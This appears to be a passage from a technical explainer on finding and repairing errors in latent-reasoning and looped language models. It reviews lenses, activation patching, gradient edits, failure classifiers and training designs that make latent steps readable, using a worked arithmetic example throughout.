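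Coconut's first four thoughts also had almost the same effect, so a search for the most influential one wouldn't clearly single out any of them. This is partly because the partner problems differ in their numbers and usually in their story, so the copied vector changes everything at once. A partner problem that differs only in its second product would give a more specific result.

The question's token positions need testing too. In CODI, restoring the vectors at those positions recovered more of the output than restoring all the latent thoughts did. If Carmen's model encoded the 8 as a 9 while processing the question, the latent thoughts would correctly multiply 5 by 9, and the earliest faulty vector would be at one of the question's positions, before the latent phase.

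### Finding the part of a thought that matters

A thought may hold the second product along with its position in the sequence and much else that has no bearing on the answer. To find the part that affects the answer, Aswal and colleagues calculated gradients, which show how a small change to each of a vector's numbers would change the model's loss, its penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. They did this for many problems and extracted the main directions in which the gradients pointed, keeping enough to account for 95% of their total size. These directions form the gradient subspace, *B*ₜ. The researchers then weakened or strengthened the part of each thought that lies in the subspace:

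$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + (\alpha - 1)\,B_t B_t^{\top} h_t$$

Setting α to 0 removes that part, setting it to 1 leaves it unchanged, and values above 1 amplify it. In Coconut on GPT-2, the subspace for arithmetic averaged 127 of the 768 possible directions. Removing it cut accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, almost as much as removing all the thoughts did. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at 34.6%. In CODI, the subspace averaged 36 directions, and removing it cut accuracy from 41.8% to 35.7%, much less than removing all the thoughts did.

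These results show that most of Coconut's useful information is in a small part of each thought, and why an engineer needs random edits for comparison. Amplifying the gradient subspace fivefold changed 48.2% of Coconut's arithmetic answers, but amplifying random directions fivefold changed 60.2%. For CODI at 25 times the normal strength, the figures were 39.2% and 90.8%. A large enough disturbance changes the answer wherever the engineer applies it, so a changed answer after a strong edit is weak evidence about the original error.

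Aswal and colleagues' main version calculates the gradients from the correct answer, which the engineer may not have. They got nearly the same results using the model's predicted answer instead. For Coconut, removing the subspace found this way left accuracy at 9.9%. The engineer could therefore narrow down an edit without an answer key, for example by copying only the influential part of a donor's vector 4. But the directions summarize many problems, and they don't show which value a thought holds or whether it is wrong.

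### Moving a thought towards the right answer

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, tested whether editing the thoughts can control the answer. They used Coconut and CODI to train models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, again with six thoughts. They then cut the sequence of thoughts short, changed one early thought slightly, or replaced the whole sequence with one from another problem.

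They made the slight changes in two ways. One rotated the thought part of the way towards the final thought of a similar training problem, without changing its length. The other, a gradient edit, moved the thought a limited distance in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer. The last column of the table converts their average change in log-probability into a multiplicative factor.

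| Intervention | Answers changed | Probability of the target answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% | × 0.86 |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% | × 0.89 |
| Rotate an early thought | 21.5% | × 2.3 |
| Gradient edit to an early thought | 24.1% | × 2.8 |
| Transplant all latent thoughts | 2.5% | × 0.95 |
| Transplant a written chain of thought | 95.0% | × 0.01 |

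When Chang and colleagues removed all the latent thoughts, only 10.7% of answers changed. Keeping the first thought preserved another 2% of answers, close to the one-sixth share of that 10.7% expected if all six thoughts mattered equally. These results support a weaker conclusion than the authors' claims that the early thoughts are causal hubs with unusual control over the outcome and that the whole sequence works as a transferable reasoning plan.

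The transplant results are hard to reconcile with the idea that latent thoughts carry a transferable plan. Replacing the latent thoughts changed 2.5% of answers, while replacing the written reasoning changed 95%. Chang and colleagues rely instead on a directional score, which measures whether the answer shifted towards the donor's. The score was 48.3% for latent thoughts and 30.0% for written reasoning.

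The meaning of that score depends on its denominator. If it is a share of the changed answers, the latent transplant moved only about 1.2% of all answers towards the donor's, compared with 28.5% for text. If it is the share of all problems on which the donor's answer became more likely, 48.3% is about what chance would produce. Neither reading supports the claim that latent thoughts transfer plans better than text. The results fit better with the earlier swap experiments, in which replacing latent thoughts changed far fewer answers than replacing written ones.

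The slight edits show that a thought can affect the answer. But they changed about twice as many answers as removing every thought did, so their effect can't just reflect what the thoughts normally contribute. The edits may add a new signal that reaches the output through the thought. Chang and colleagues don't report how many answers change after a random edit of the same size. That comparison would help measure how much of the effect depends on the edit's direction.

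### Edits that need the answer do not locate the error

The gradient edit works backwards from the correct answer to find a change that makes that answer more likely. On Carmen's failed run, it could produce the correct answer by changing a vector that was already right. If the engineer aims for 70 and edits vector 1, the edit might turn 30 into 25. The model would then add 25 and 45 to get 70, with two wrong products instead of one. This result would suggest that the error was at vector 1, although the only original error was at vector 4.

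Choosing the near-identical donor also requires some knowledge of the solution, since the engineer has to know that the second product should be 40. But the engineer chooses the replacement for its intermediate value and then checks whether it leads to the right total. A gradient edit is chosen to produce that total, so getting it is weak evidence about the intermediate steps.

An engineer could learn more from the gradient edit by applying it to each thought separately, with the same step size, and decoding the result. If the smallest successful edit is at vector 4 and the lens now shows 40 there, the error was plausibly in the second product. If the lens still shows 45, the edit may have forced the answer in some other way. Random edits of the same size would show how easily changes to each thought alter the answer.

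### Small repairs while the model is running

Chang and colleagues also used their findings to design repairs that change the thoughts during an ordinary run, without retraining the model. They tested five methods on three base models, each trained separately with Coconut and with CODI. The table gives the smallest and largest gain on GSM8K across the six resulting models.

| Change to the thoughts | Gain in percentage points |
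|---|---|
| Move the average of the last two thoughts towards a predicted written-step vector | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Rotate an early thought towards a similar training problem's last thought | 0.4 to 1.4 |
| Move an early thought up the gradient of the correct answer's probability | 0.4 to 1.8 |
| Mix in some of the embeddings of the tokens the model favors | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Lower a learned "energy" score | 0.5 to 1.2 |

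Chang and colleagues first trained a linear map to turn latent thoughts into the vectors the same kind of model produces at the end of written steps. The mapped vectors were much closer to the real ones than the unmapped thoughts, which they take as evidence that the thoughts are faithful, compressed reasoning steps. But a map could also score well by predicting features common to all written steps, without recovering the number in any particular one. Chang and colleagues also applied the logit lens, whose top token matched the written step 38% of the time.

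The energy score comes from a small network trained to give each thought a lower score than the one before, which it did along 99% of the sequences. The network could do this by recognizing each thought's position, so a falling score doesn't show that the model is getting closer to a correct solution. The score could fall steadily throughout Carmen's faulty run even though the run ends at the wrong answer, 75.

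All five methods gained a little on every test, including harder arithmetic and StrategyQA, so the improvement is probably not just chance. It may be slightly overstated for Coconut on Qwen3-8B, the model on which the researchers chose the strength of each edit. The accuracies they list for the validation problems are identical to those for the test problems, so they may have tuned the edits on the test set. They used the same settings for the other models and datasets, where the gains were similar.

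It is also unclear what the gradient method uses in place of the correct answer at test time. If it uses the correct answer itself, nobody could apply the repair to a new question. The rotation avoids this difficulty because it takes its direction from a training problem. But at the chosen setting it covers only a tenth of the angle between the two thoughts, and there is no particular reason to expect the training problem's last thought to contain Carmen's missing 40.

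The small gains also suggest that these methods rarely correct a specific mistake. In the earlier test, rotating an early thought changed 21.5% of answers, but using rotation as a repair raised GSM8K accuracy by at most 1.4 points. If the edits were similarly strong, most of the changes either replaced one wrong answer with another or were offset by correct answers that became wrong. The methods apply the same kind of edit to every problem, whether or not the model has made an error, so an engineer can't use a better average to work out what went wrong in any one run.

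A more precise repair would change the value in a thought and nothing else. The directions found by the Jacobian lens might make that possible. Aswal and colleagues propose testing whether a few of these directions are enough to describe the gradient subspaces. If they are, the engineer would know which readable numbers in a thought are likely to affect the answer, and could swap one without finding a donor problem. An attribution graph could then help trace where the 45 came from, once someone had trained transcoders that work on latent thoughts.

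## Locating errors in recurrent-depth models

With Coconut, an engineer has six vectors to decode and patch. A recurrent-depth model produces many more, because it computes a hidden state for every token on each pass through its loop. If Carmen's question is 50 tokens long and Huginn makes 32 passes, the engineer has 1,600 states to examine before the model has written anything.

An error in this grid may arise at a particular token, at a particular pass, or at neither. Huginn might encode the 8 wrongly at that token's position, so that every later position uses the wrong number. It might have the right product at pass 10 and lose it by pass 20. Or the state might never settle, so that the answer depends on when the loop stops.

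If the model also writes out its solution, the engineer can find the bad line first, then focus on the passes that produced the 45. Without a written solution, the error could be anywhere in the grid.

### Reading Huginn after each pass

Lu and colleagues prompted Huginn to answer problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 without showing any working. They ran 16 passes and decoded the state after each of the four layers in the loop, using both the logit lens and the coda lens. After the fourth layer, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships", while the coda lens gave almost nothing but digits and minus signs. After the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words such as "clarification".

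An engineer who used the same lens on every layer would see the digits disappear and return in each pass, and might conclude that the model kept losing its result. It is safer to follow one layer from pass to pass, using the lens that suits that layer.

Lu and colleagues tracked how the intermediate and final results ranked after each pass in 67 problems that Huginn got right, all with two different single digits as those results. If the model worked through 2 × 3 + 1 in order, 6 should rise in the rankings first and 7 later. On average, both rose quickly in the first few passes, and the final answer ranked higher throughout. But in most problems the two results changed places around pass 6, and the researchers left this for later work.

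The control in this comparison is weak because Lu and colleagues compared the two digits with the word "the", which any model predicting a number would rank low. Comparing them with an unrelated digit would have shown whether 6 and 7 rose because the model had computed them or because it had narrowed its options to digits. The researchers say their results don't rule out latent step-by-step reasoning, which may be too subtle or too spread out for these lenses to detect, and they suggest activation patching as a next step.

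Without written reasoning, extra passes also did little for Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, which was 3.11% with 4 passes, 4.93% with 32 and 4.62% with 256. With written reasoning and 64 passes, it solved 24.87% of the problems under strict scoring and 38.13% under a more lenient rule. So when Huginn answers a word problem directly and gets it wrong, an engineer can't assume that the loop contains a nearly correct calculation with one bad step.

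Single runs are sometimes easier to interpret than the averages. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, used Huginn's coda to decode six runs at four points, up to step 64. For three of these runs, the table gives the top-ranked token at the last three points.

| Problem | Step 32 | Step 48 | Step 64 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3 × 2) + 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| (8 − 2) + 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
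| (3 − 2) + 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

In the first run, the intermediate result appears before the final one, an order that Lu and colleagues did not find on average. In the second, the model seems to have done the subtraction but never finished the addition, although 8 had risen to third place by the end, so the error is plausibly in the addition. The third run is harder to interpret. The 1 at step 32 could be the result of 3 − 2, but 1 was among the top three tokens at that step in all six runs, whatever the problem. Du and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often a failed run can be read this way.

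### Where training makes the states readable

Ouro's training applies a loss at the end of every pass, so the state after each pass learns to predict the next token. Huginn's training applies a loss only to the output after the coda. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) measured the effect of this difference by checking, on eight prompts, how often the plain logit lens's top token matched the token the model went on to write.

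| State | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the loop | 1% to 7% | 15% to 25% |
| End of a pass, where Ouro's training applies its loss | 64% to 71% | no separate loss |
| After the coda | no coda | 63% |

Huginn's intermediate states are weakly readable at every depth, probably because its training varies the number of passes and so exposes the output layer to states from many depths. Ouro's states are hard to read in the middle of a pass, but the state at the end of each pass can be read as a rough prediction of the next token. After the third of its four passes, this prediction matched the final output for 92% of tokens.

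Suppose Ouro writes 45 for Carmen's second product, and its drafts after the four passes were 40, 40, 45 and 45. The engineer would look at the third pass, where the draft changed from the correct 40 to 45. But a draft can differ from the final answer without being an error. When Wang and Reid gave Ouro 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared after the second pass, and the full answer settled only in the fourth.

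The drafts cover only the token the model is about to write. The Jacobian lens, which translates a state by its average effect on later computation, can also detect ideas the model uses to reach that token. Wang and Reid asked Ouro and Huginn which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira, and its readings for Italy grew stronger from pass to pass while those for the euro fell after the second pass. Huginn answered the euro, and Italy barely appeared in its readings at any depth. Huginn seems to have skipped the step of identifying the country and followed the association between 2002 and the euro instead.

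That diagnosis could be wrong because the lens can't detect information that has no effect on the next token. If Carmen's model were storing 30 while it multiplied 5 by 8, the lens might miss the 30, and the engineer might wrongly report that the model had skipped the first product.

The lens also has a short range. On Huginn it works only on states within about two passes of the one the researchers fitted it to, and on Ouro it can't carry a concept across the boundary between passes. When Wang and Reid fitted a lens to Ouro's final output, the first three passes seemed to contain mostly punctuation. Lenses fitted separately to each pass showed the right concepts from the second pass on. An engineer using only the first lens would have placed the start of the reasoning, and perhaps the error, in the wrong pass.

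### A change to one pass may not last

Wang and Reid tested what each pass contributes by replacing one concept with another in Ouro's hidden states and recording whether the answer changed to match. They ran 192 trials in each condition.

| Passes changed | Answers that followed the new concept |
|---|---|
| Second only | 21% |
| Third only | 29% |
| Fourth only | 25% |
| Second to fourth | 38% |

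Single-pass edits failed for different reasons depending on the pass. When an edit to the second pass failed, the new answer typically reached seventh place by the end of that pass, then fell to 44th by the fourth while the original returned to first. The later passes had recomputed the original answer from the question. An edit to the fourth pass came too late. The original answer was already in first place, and the edit raised the new one only to about 11th.

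If a patch doesn't change the answer, the error may still have begun in the patched pass. For example, if the engineer corrects Carmen's second product in one Ouro pass and the total stays at 75, a later pass may have overwritten the correction. Decoding the end of every later pass would show whether this happened. The engineer can also hold the correction in place through the remaining passes, but then a changed answer no longer identifies the pass where the error began.

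An edit that is too narrow can also make an important pass look irrelevant. When Wang and Reid removed a single concept's direction from Ouro's second pass, all 42 correct answers stayed correct. When they removed the ten directions that best described each state, only six did. Removing ten random directions left at least 87% of the answers correct, so the number of directions removed does not by itself explain the damage.

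Huginn behaves differently because it receives the encoded question again at every pass. Wang and Reid ran it for 16 passes and, partway through, replaced that encoding with one from a prompt that differed by one word. The answer switched to the new prompt's in all 30 tests, even when they made the swap at pass 12. The old answer faded within about two passes.

On prompts like these, an error in an early pass would be unlikely to survive to the end on its own. An error that persists through all of Huginn's passes is more likely one that the loop keeps producing from the encoded question. At a late pass on Carmen's problem, the engineer could replace the encoded question with a version that has 7 sudokus. If the total falls from 75 to 70, the model is still calculating from the number of sudokus, and searching the early passes for a single bad state would probably be a waste of time.

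### When a step has a known place in the grid

Researchers have located intermediate results most precisely in small models that follow chains of facts. The model first memorizes many facts of the form "A's teacher is B" or "B's employer is C". It then receives a starting entity and a list of relations, and must name the entity at the end of the chain. Researchers know every intermediate entity, so they have a gold trace for each problem.

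Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, found that two looped designs trained on this task store their intermediate results differently. One design keeps the current entity at a single token position, just before the answer, and moves one link along the chain per pass, so a wrong entity after the fifth pass would point to a particular link. The other stores each result at the position of the relation that produced it, and the calculation moves along the question by about one or two positions per pass. In that design, the token position identifies the link, and the pass number does so only roughly. An engineer has to find out which layout a model uses before using the token position and pass number of an error to identify the faulty link.

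Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, tested whether such a model uses the entities that a probe can read from it. They gave a six-pass model chains of ten links and, at one token position and one pass, replaced only the part of the state that identifies the entity:

$$h' = h + P\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h)$$

Here *P* keeps only the directions the probe associates with entities. The donor run had reached a different entity but had the same relations left to follow. Patching at passes 2 to 5 changed the final answer to the one implied by the donor's entity in 79% to 97% of cases, at least 67 percentage points more often than a random patch of the same size did.

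They also tried donors that had reached the same entity by another route. These left the original answer unchanged in more than 99.5% of cases, which is good evidence that the patch transferred the entity and little else that affected the answer. Carmen's engineer could use the same control by copying a 40 that came from 4 × 10 into a run that already has 40. The total should stay at 70, and if it doesn't, the patch is carrying something besides the product.

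A single pass can still contain several reasoning steps. One pass after a patch, the next two entities in the chain had usually changed to match, and the third had changed in 31% to 71% of cases. Finding the pass in which an error occurred in this model would therefore narrow the error down only to two or three links.

These patches redirected runs in which the model had followed the chain correctly up to that point, but Liang and colleagues also patched runs that were failing. They trained their models on inputs of up to 12 tokens, then gave the first design inputs of 30. Over links 12 to 19, it took the next step correctly only 5.5% of the time. When they replaced the state that held the current entity with the state from the same pass of a run on just the first 20 tokens, the figure rose to 83.6%. They left the relations unchanged, so most of the fault must have been in the state they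 replaced. This method both locates and repairs the error, at least in individual steps, but it requires a shorter version of the same problem that the model handles well, which is easy to make for a chain but not for most word problems.

In the second design, a state could contain the right entity and still be where the calculation failed. Liang and colleagues copied an early entity to a later position, either as soon as the model had computed it or after more passes. The older copy could still be read as the correct entity 96.9% of the time, but the model's score for the correct next step fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding the average difference between new and old states to the older copy brought the score back up to 0.698. If an engineer reads 40 at the right position in Carmen's run, the second product is correct, but the model may be unable to use it.

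Errors in these models tend to stay. If *h*ₖ is the chance that link *k* goes wrong when all the earlier ones were right, the chance that a chain of *K* links is right throughout is

$$S_K = \prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-h_k)$$

If each link had a 2% chance of error, 82% of ten-link chains would be entirely right, but only 55% of thirty-link chains would be. Liang and colleagues found no lasting recovery after a first error in the runs of the first design that they examined, so the first wrong link is a sensible place to look. The first wrong link would be a poorer guide in Ouro, where later passes can restore an answer that an edit has displaced.

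These findings all come from small models trained on artificial tasks. On some arithmetic tasks, the same two designs reached right answers although many of the expected intermediate results were unreadable, so a gap in the trace does not prove an error even in these models.

### Detecting a failed run from its states

Du and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from Huginn's hidden states whether its answer would be right. For each of the 32 passes, they averaged the states of all the output tokens. The classifier, a small transformer, processed these averages in order and produced one score for the run. The last column of the table shows what a classifier would get by always predicting the more common outcome, calculated from Huginn's accuracy in the study.

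| Dataset | Classifier accuracy | AUROC | Always predicting the common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 82.0% | 88.4 | 67.4% |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 96.0% | 98.7 | 51.7% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 62.3% | 67.1 | 50.0% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 79.0% | 80.7 | 72.2% |

The results are strong on SVAMP and modest on the last two datasets. They are evidence only of detection, because each run has a single label, right or wrong, and the averaging mixes the token that states a wrong product with all the words around it. Du and colleagues also trained classifiers on only the first few passes. Scores improved as they added passes, then levelled off. The error did not necessarily arise at the pass where the classifier first predicts failure, since an early prediction may mean only that the question looks hard.

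Question difficulty could account for much of the SVAMP score. Huginn starts from random noise, so it can give different answers to the same question, but it rarely did. With 32 passes, all the sampled answers were wrong on 454 of 1,000 problems and all were right on 486. A classifier could do well on those 940 by recognizing hard questions, without learning anything about the course of a run.

The other 60 problems are a better test, because right and wrong answers to them can be told apart only by differences between runs. Choosing an answer at random solved 51.7% of the 1,000 problems, which implies about 31 of the 60. When Du and colleagues used the classifier to choose among 20 samples, the share rose to 53.8%, or about 52 of the 60. The states therefore seem to contain a signal about the individual run.

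Those mixed problems could also help locate errors. With Huginn, unlike CODI, the donor could be a successful run on the same question. The engineer would find the first token where the two runs differ, then copy states from the successful run into the failed one at that token, one pass at a time. Only 6% of SVAMP problems had such a pair of runs at 32 passes, and 13.6% did at 16 passes. Some patches may also fade before they reach the output, because Huginn rebuilds much of its state from the question.

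### Puzzle solvers whose whole answer is visible after each pass

Some small recursive models produce an entire solution at once instead of one token at a time. The best known is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which takes a Sudoku grid with blank cells and updates a latent state over several passes. Its training, like Ouro's, applies a loss after each pass, so the engineer can decode a complete grid from each one. If a cell should contain 7 and the decoded digits over five passes are 3, 7, 7, 4 and 4, the model reached the correct digit at the second pass and replaced it with a wrong one at the fourth.

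Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) can reach a correct solution and then lose it. On a Sudoku puzzle with only one row blank, HRM had the right solution after two passes, but further changes to its state introduced errors. Its answer stayed stable only about 75% of the time on such easy puzzles, and it sometimes failed with a single blank cell. This seems to happen because HRM was trained on very hard puzzles, which gave it few examples of keeping a finished solution unchanged. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed the problem.

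Failures on hard puzzles are more difficult to diagnose. In a single puzzle, the error usually drops a little, stays level for many passes, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never does. Averaging over many puzzles hides this pattern, because the average error falls smoothly with each pass. Ren and Liu describe two kinds of failure. In one, the state wanders or oscillates until the passes run out, so it never settles on a mistake that could be traced to a particular pass. In the other, the state converges on a wrong solution.

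They suggest that these wrong solutions are nearly consistent grids, and they measure this by counting repeated digits:

$$E = \sum_{u}\sum_{d=1}^{9}\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{count}(d,u)-1\big)$$

where *u* runs over every row, column and box. A legal grid scores 0. Changing one cell of a finished grid from 7 to 4 gives a score of 3, because its row, its column and its box now each contain two 4s. The engineer can therefore detect a bad grid without the answer key, and with a single wrong cell, the place where the three conflicts meet is the error.

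When the state has settled on a wrong solution, correcting one cell may not help. In the example Ren and Liu mapped, the conflict count first rose along the path from the wrong solution to the right one, and states near the wrong solution moved back towards it. States that began closer to the right solution reached it in one or two passes. The error was that the state approached the wrong solution, and no single cell or pass fully accounts for that.

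The most effective repairs did not involve locating errors. Ren and Liu relabelled the digits in each puzzle, for example by changing every 1 to a 5, and ran several saved versions of the model. They then took a majority vote among the runs that finished. Together with extra training data, this raised accuracy on a set of very hard puzzles from 55.0% to 96.9%.

*Speed is Confidence* (2026) also relabelled the digits in puzzles that its own Sudoku solver had failed, and the solver solved at least one relabelled version of 89.3% of them. The failed grids typically had only one to three wrong cells, all in the same row or box, which the paper attributes to an early wrong digit that spread. Decoding the grid after each pass could test this by showing which cell went wrong first. But relabelling doesn't change a puzzle's logic, so the solver was able to make the necessary deductions in most of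 the puzzles it failed. An engineer who found the first wrong cell would still have to explain why the solver filled it correctly when the digits were relabelled.

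## Training latent reasoners so that errors can be located

Most of the latent reasoners described so far learned only to produce the right answer or to match a teacher's vectors at one token. Ouro is a partial exception because its training applies a loss at the end of every pass. In the other models, an engineer has to search for intermediate results that nobody trained the model to make readable.

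Several newer designs are intended to make latent steps readable from the start. Most of their tests measure decodability, or whether someone can recover the steps from the vectors. Locating an error also requires that the decoded steps accurately reflect the model's reasoning when it is wrong, and that the answer depend on those steps.

### Giving each thought a written step to match

The most direct approach is to train each latent thought to predict the written step it replaces. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, do this with a second language model, the decoder, which they use only in training. (They are a different group from the Wei and colleagues who built CALR.) The decoder receives one thought, without the question, and has to write the matching step of the gold trace. On Carmen's problem, it would have to write "10 × 3 = 30" from the first thought and "5 × 8 = 40" from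 the second. The loss combines this task with predicting the answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_{\text{step}}\sum_{k}\log p_{\text{dec}}(s_k \mid z_k)\;-\;\lambda_{\text{ans}}\log p(a \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_K)$$

Here *z*ₖ is the *k*th thought, *s*ₖ the written step, *x* the question and *a* the answer. The model doesn't use the decoder to answer, so the decoder adds no computation at inference, but an engineer can reattach it to read the thoughts from a failed run.

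The team was trying to fix a training failure. Coconut's accuracy generally improved as they raised the number of latent steps from one to four, but with five it sometimes collapsed, to as low as 12.5%. The failed model's vectors were nearly identical and decoded mostly to numbers, with almost no plus or minus signs. Step supervision kept the vectors distinct.

The table shows accuracy on the standard arithmetic test when the team added the decoder to CODI.

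| Base model | Direct answer | CODI | CODI with step supervision | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1% | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 1B | 28.8% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3B | 38.3% | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama 8B | 39.5% | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

Coconut gained more, rising from 36.6% to 44.8% on GPT-2, slightly better than written reasoning. On the two larger models, though, written reasoning was still 8 to 9 points ahead. Training also requires a gold trace for every problem and a second model in memory. Pairing Llama 1B with a larger decoder of 3 or 8 billion parameters lowered accuracy to about 50%, below that of CODI without a decoder.

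The decoder has a clear advantage over the logit lens for debugging because it writes whole equations, while the logit lens rarely shows plus and minus signs. The decoder could therefore reveal that Coconut added Bailey's allowance instead of subtracting it. In one published example, four thoughts decode to 0.3 × 120 = 36, 120 − 36 = 84, ¾ × 84 = 63 and 84 − 63 = 21. But the examples all come from problems the model solved, and the team did not measure how often the decoder finds the first wrong step in a failed run.

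The decoder, like a flexible probe, may do the multiplication itself instead of reading the product from the thought. It learned from correct equations, so if a thought holds 5, 8 and a wrong product of 45, the decoder may still write "5 × 8 = 40". An engineer could check this by giving the decoder the opening "5 × 8 =" with the suspect thought, then with a thought from an unrelated problem. If the decoder writes 45 only with the suspect thought, the wrong product came from that thought.

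### Leaving some steps in writing

A model can also mix latent and written steps, so that a reviewer can read some of the reasoning. *HybridCoT* keeps critical text such as mathematical operations and compresses the rest into latent tokens. According to *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026), HybridCoT writes each block of text in full before compressing it, which shortens the context the model has to keep but doesn't reduce the number of tokens it generates. This is convenient for debugging because an engineer could save each block before the model compresses it and mark the first wrong step, as in ordinary written reasoning. If the saved text is correct but the answer is wrong, the compression may have lost information.

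Other hybrids never write the latent part, so what a reviewer can see depends on how the model chooses what to write. HyRea, the system in *Learning to Reason over Continuous Tokens with Reinforcement Learning*, first trains on solutions in which embeddings replace low-entropy steps, the ones the model was most sure of. *SYNLAT* (2026) describes another method that uses confidence to choose which spans to make latent. This saves tokens where mistakes are probably rarest, but it hides confident mistakes. If Carmen's model were certain that 5 × 8 = 45, that step would be among the first left out of the text.

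These papers mainly claim to improve efficiency. HyRea reportedly keeps or improves accuracy on mathematical benchmarks with far fewer tokens. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, reports that an earlier hybrid also preserved accuracy. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes HybridCoT as only partially interpretable. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) converts latent steps into readable pseudo-text, but gives only qualitative evidence that this text matches the surrounding reasoning.

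Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, found that ordinary Coconut often jumps straight to the answer when its latent phase is cut short. When they mixed examples from earlier training stages into the later ones, much as in the mixed-stage Coconut, the model wrote out the remaining steps instead. This change also raised GPT-2's accuracy with fully latent reasoning from 34.1% to 41.1%, compared with 43.6% for written reasoning.

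### How far apart to put the checkpoints

Suppose a model writes a checkpoint, a short statement of its current results, after every *k* latent steps. If one checkpoint is right and the next is wrong, the first error lies in the *k* steps between them or in the writing of the second checkpoint. For a solution of *N* steps, with *c* vectors per latent step and *w* tokens per checkpoint, the total length is

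$$cN + w\left\lceil \frac{N}{k} \right\rceil$$

The following invented example has 12 steps, two vectors per latent step and ten tokens per checkpoint. Writing out all 12 steps at ten tokens each would take 120 tokens.

| Latent steps per checkpoint | Written tokens | Total length, including vectors | Latent steps left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 34 | 12 |
| 6 | 20 | 44 | 6 |
| 4 | 30 | 54 | 4 |
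| 3 | 40 | 64 | 3 |
| 2 | 60 | 84 | 2 |
| 1 | 120 | 144 | 1 |

Narrowing the search from 12 steps to six takes ten tokens, but narrowing it from two to one takes 60 and makes the solution longer than ordinary written reasoning. It may be more efficient to use a checkpoint every four steps and, after a failure, have the model redo only the suspect steps in writing. If a third of runs fail, this averages about 67 positions per problem, compared with 84 for a checkpoint every two steps. However, the written version may not repeat the mistake.

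The bound also requires each checkpoint to include every result that later steps will use. Suppose Carmen's model computes 10 × 3 = 35 and 5 × 8 = 40, writes only "40" at the checkpoint, and then answers 75. The checkpoint is correct, so a reviewer would blame the addition, even though the error was in the first multiplication, before the checkpoint.

An engineer can also edit a written checkpoint, for example by correcting 45 to 40, without having to find a vector that represents 40. But if the model can still attend to the earlier thoughts, it may take 45 from them and ignore the correction. Designers could block that access after each checkpoint. The model would then rely more on the text, but its accuracy might fall if the checkpoint left out something useful.

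### Scoring each latent step

A process reward model would estimate after each latent thought whether the reasoning was still sound, and a sharp drop in its score would suggest where the reasoning went wrong. The classifier that Du and colleagues trained on Huginn gives each run a single score, so it can detect a failure but not locate it.

The thoughts are hard to label. A judge could grade the equations that SIM-CoT's decoder produces, but the reward model would then learn any mistakes the decoder makes. Scoring each thought by sampling continuations from it, as Math-Shepherd does for written steps, doesn't require reading the vectors. *ProcessThinker* (2026) reports that training a video-reasoning model on scores from sampled continuations improved its accuracy on four benchmarks, though the scores can be noisy.

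The modified Coconut could support the same kind of labelling, because it can switch to text after any latent step. Cui and colleagues sampled 100 written continuations after each number of latent steps, to study the variety of solutions rather than to find errors. At least one continuation reached the right answer on 82.3% of problems after one latent step, and on 69.1% after five. The figure also fell when they fixed written steps instead of latent ones, from 62.2% to 44.1%, so some decline is normal as the model commits to more of a solution.

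If 80 of 100 continuations succeeded after the first latent step of Carmen's failed run, but only 15 of 100 after the second, the drop would point to an error in the second product. But a continuation can recalculate 5 × 8 from the question and still succeed, so the method may mark the error too late, as it can with written solutions.

### Anchoring thoughts to a page that a decoder can read

CALR, whose answers depend heavily on its latents, uses images of written solutions as a reference. Wei and colleagues train it in two stages. They first render each gold trace as a page of text, which a text-recognition model converts into 256 vectors. A smaller network compresses these into 32 latents, giving more of them to the denser parts of the page. The recognition model has to reproduce the text from the full set of latents and from each latent alone on an otherwise blank page. A separate reader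 model learns to recover the answer and the solution from the latents without seeing the question.

The researchers then freeze the reader and the recognition model, and train CALR to generate the 32 latents from the question. With *z* for the latents, *c* for the written solution and *y* for the answer, the main loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_{\text{reader}}(y \mid z) - \eta \log p_{\text{reader}}(c \mid z) - \lambda \log p_{\text{OCR}}(c \mid z)$$

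where OCR refers to the recognition model. The first term differs from SIM-CoT's answer loss in an important way. SIM-CoT can reduce its loss by working out the answer from the question, but CALR's reader never sees the question, so the latents have to contain whatever the answer needs. CALR also learns to produce its latents in four blocks of eight. For later blocks, training hides the question half the time, which forces the model to build on the blocks it has already produced.

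The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. GSM-Hard contains the same word problems as GSM8K with larger numbers.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 26.2% | 9.5% |
| Coconut | 16.1% | 5.2% |
| CODI | 7.1% | 2.0% |
| Render-of-Thought | 37.8% | 14.1% |
| CALR | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Written steps | 81.2% | 53.4% |

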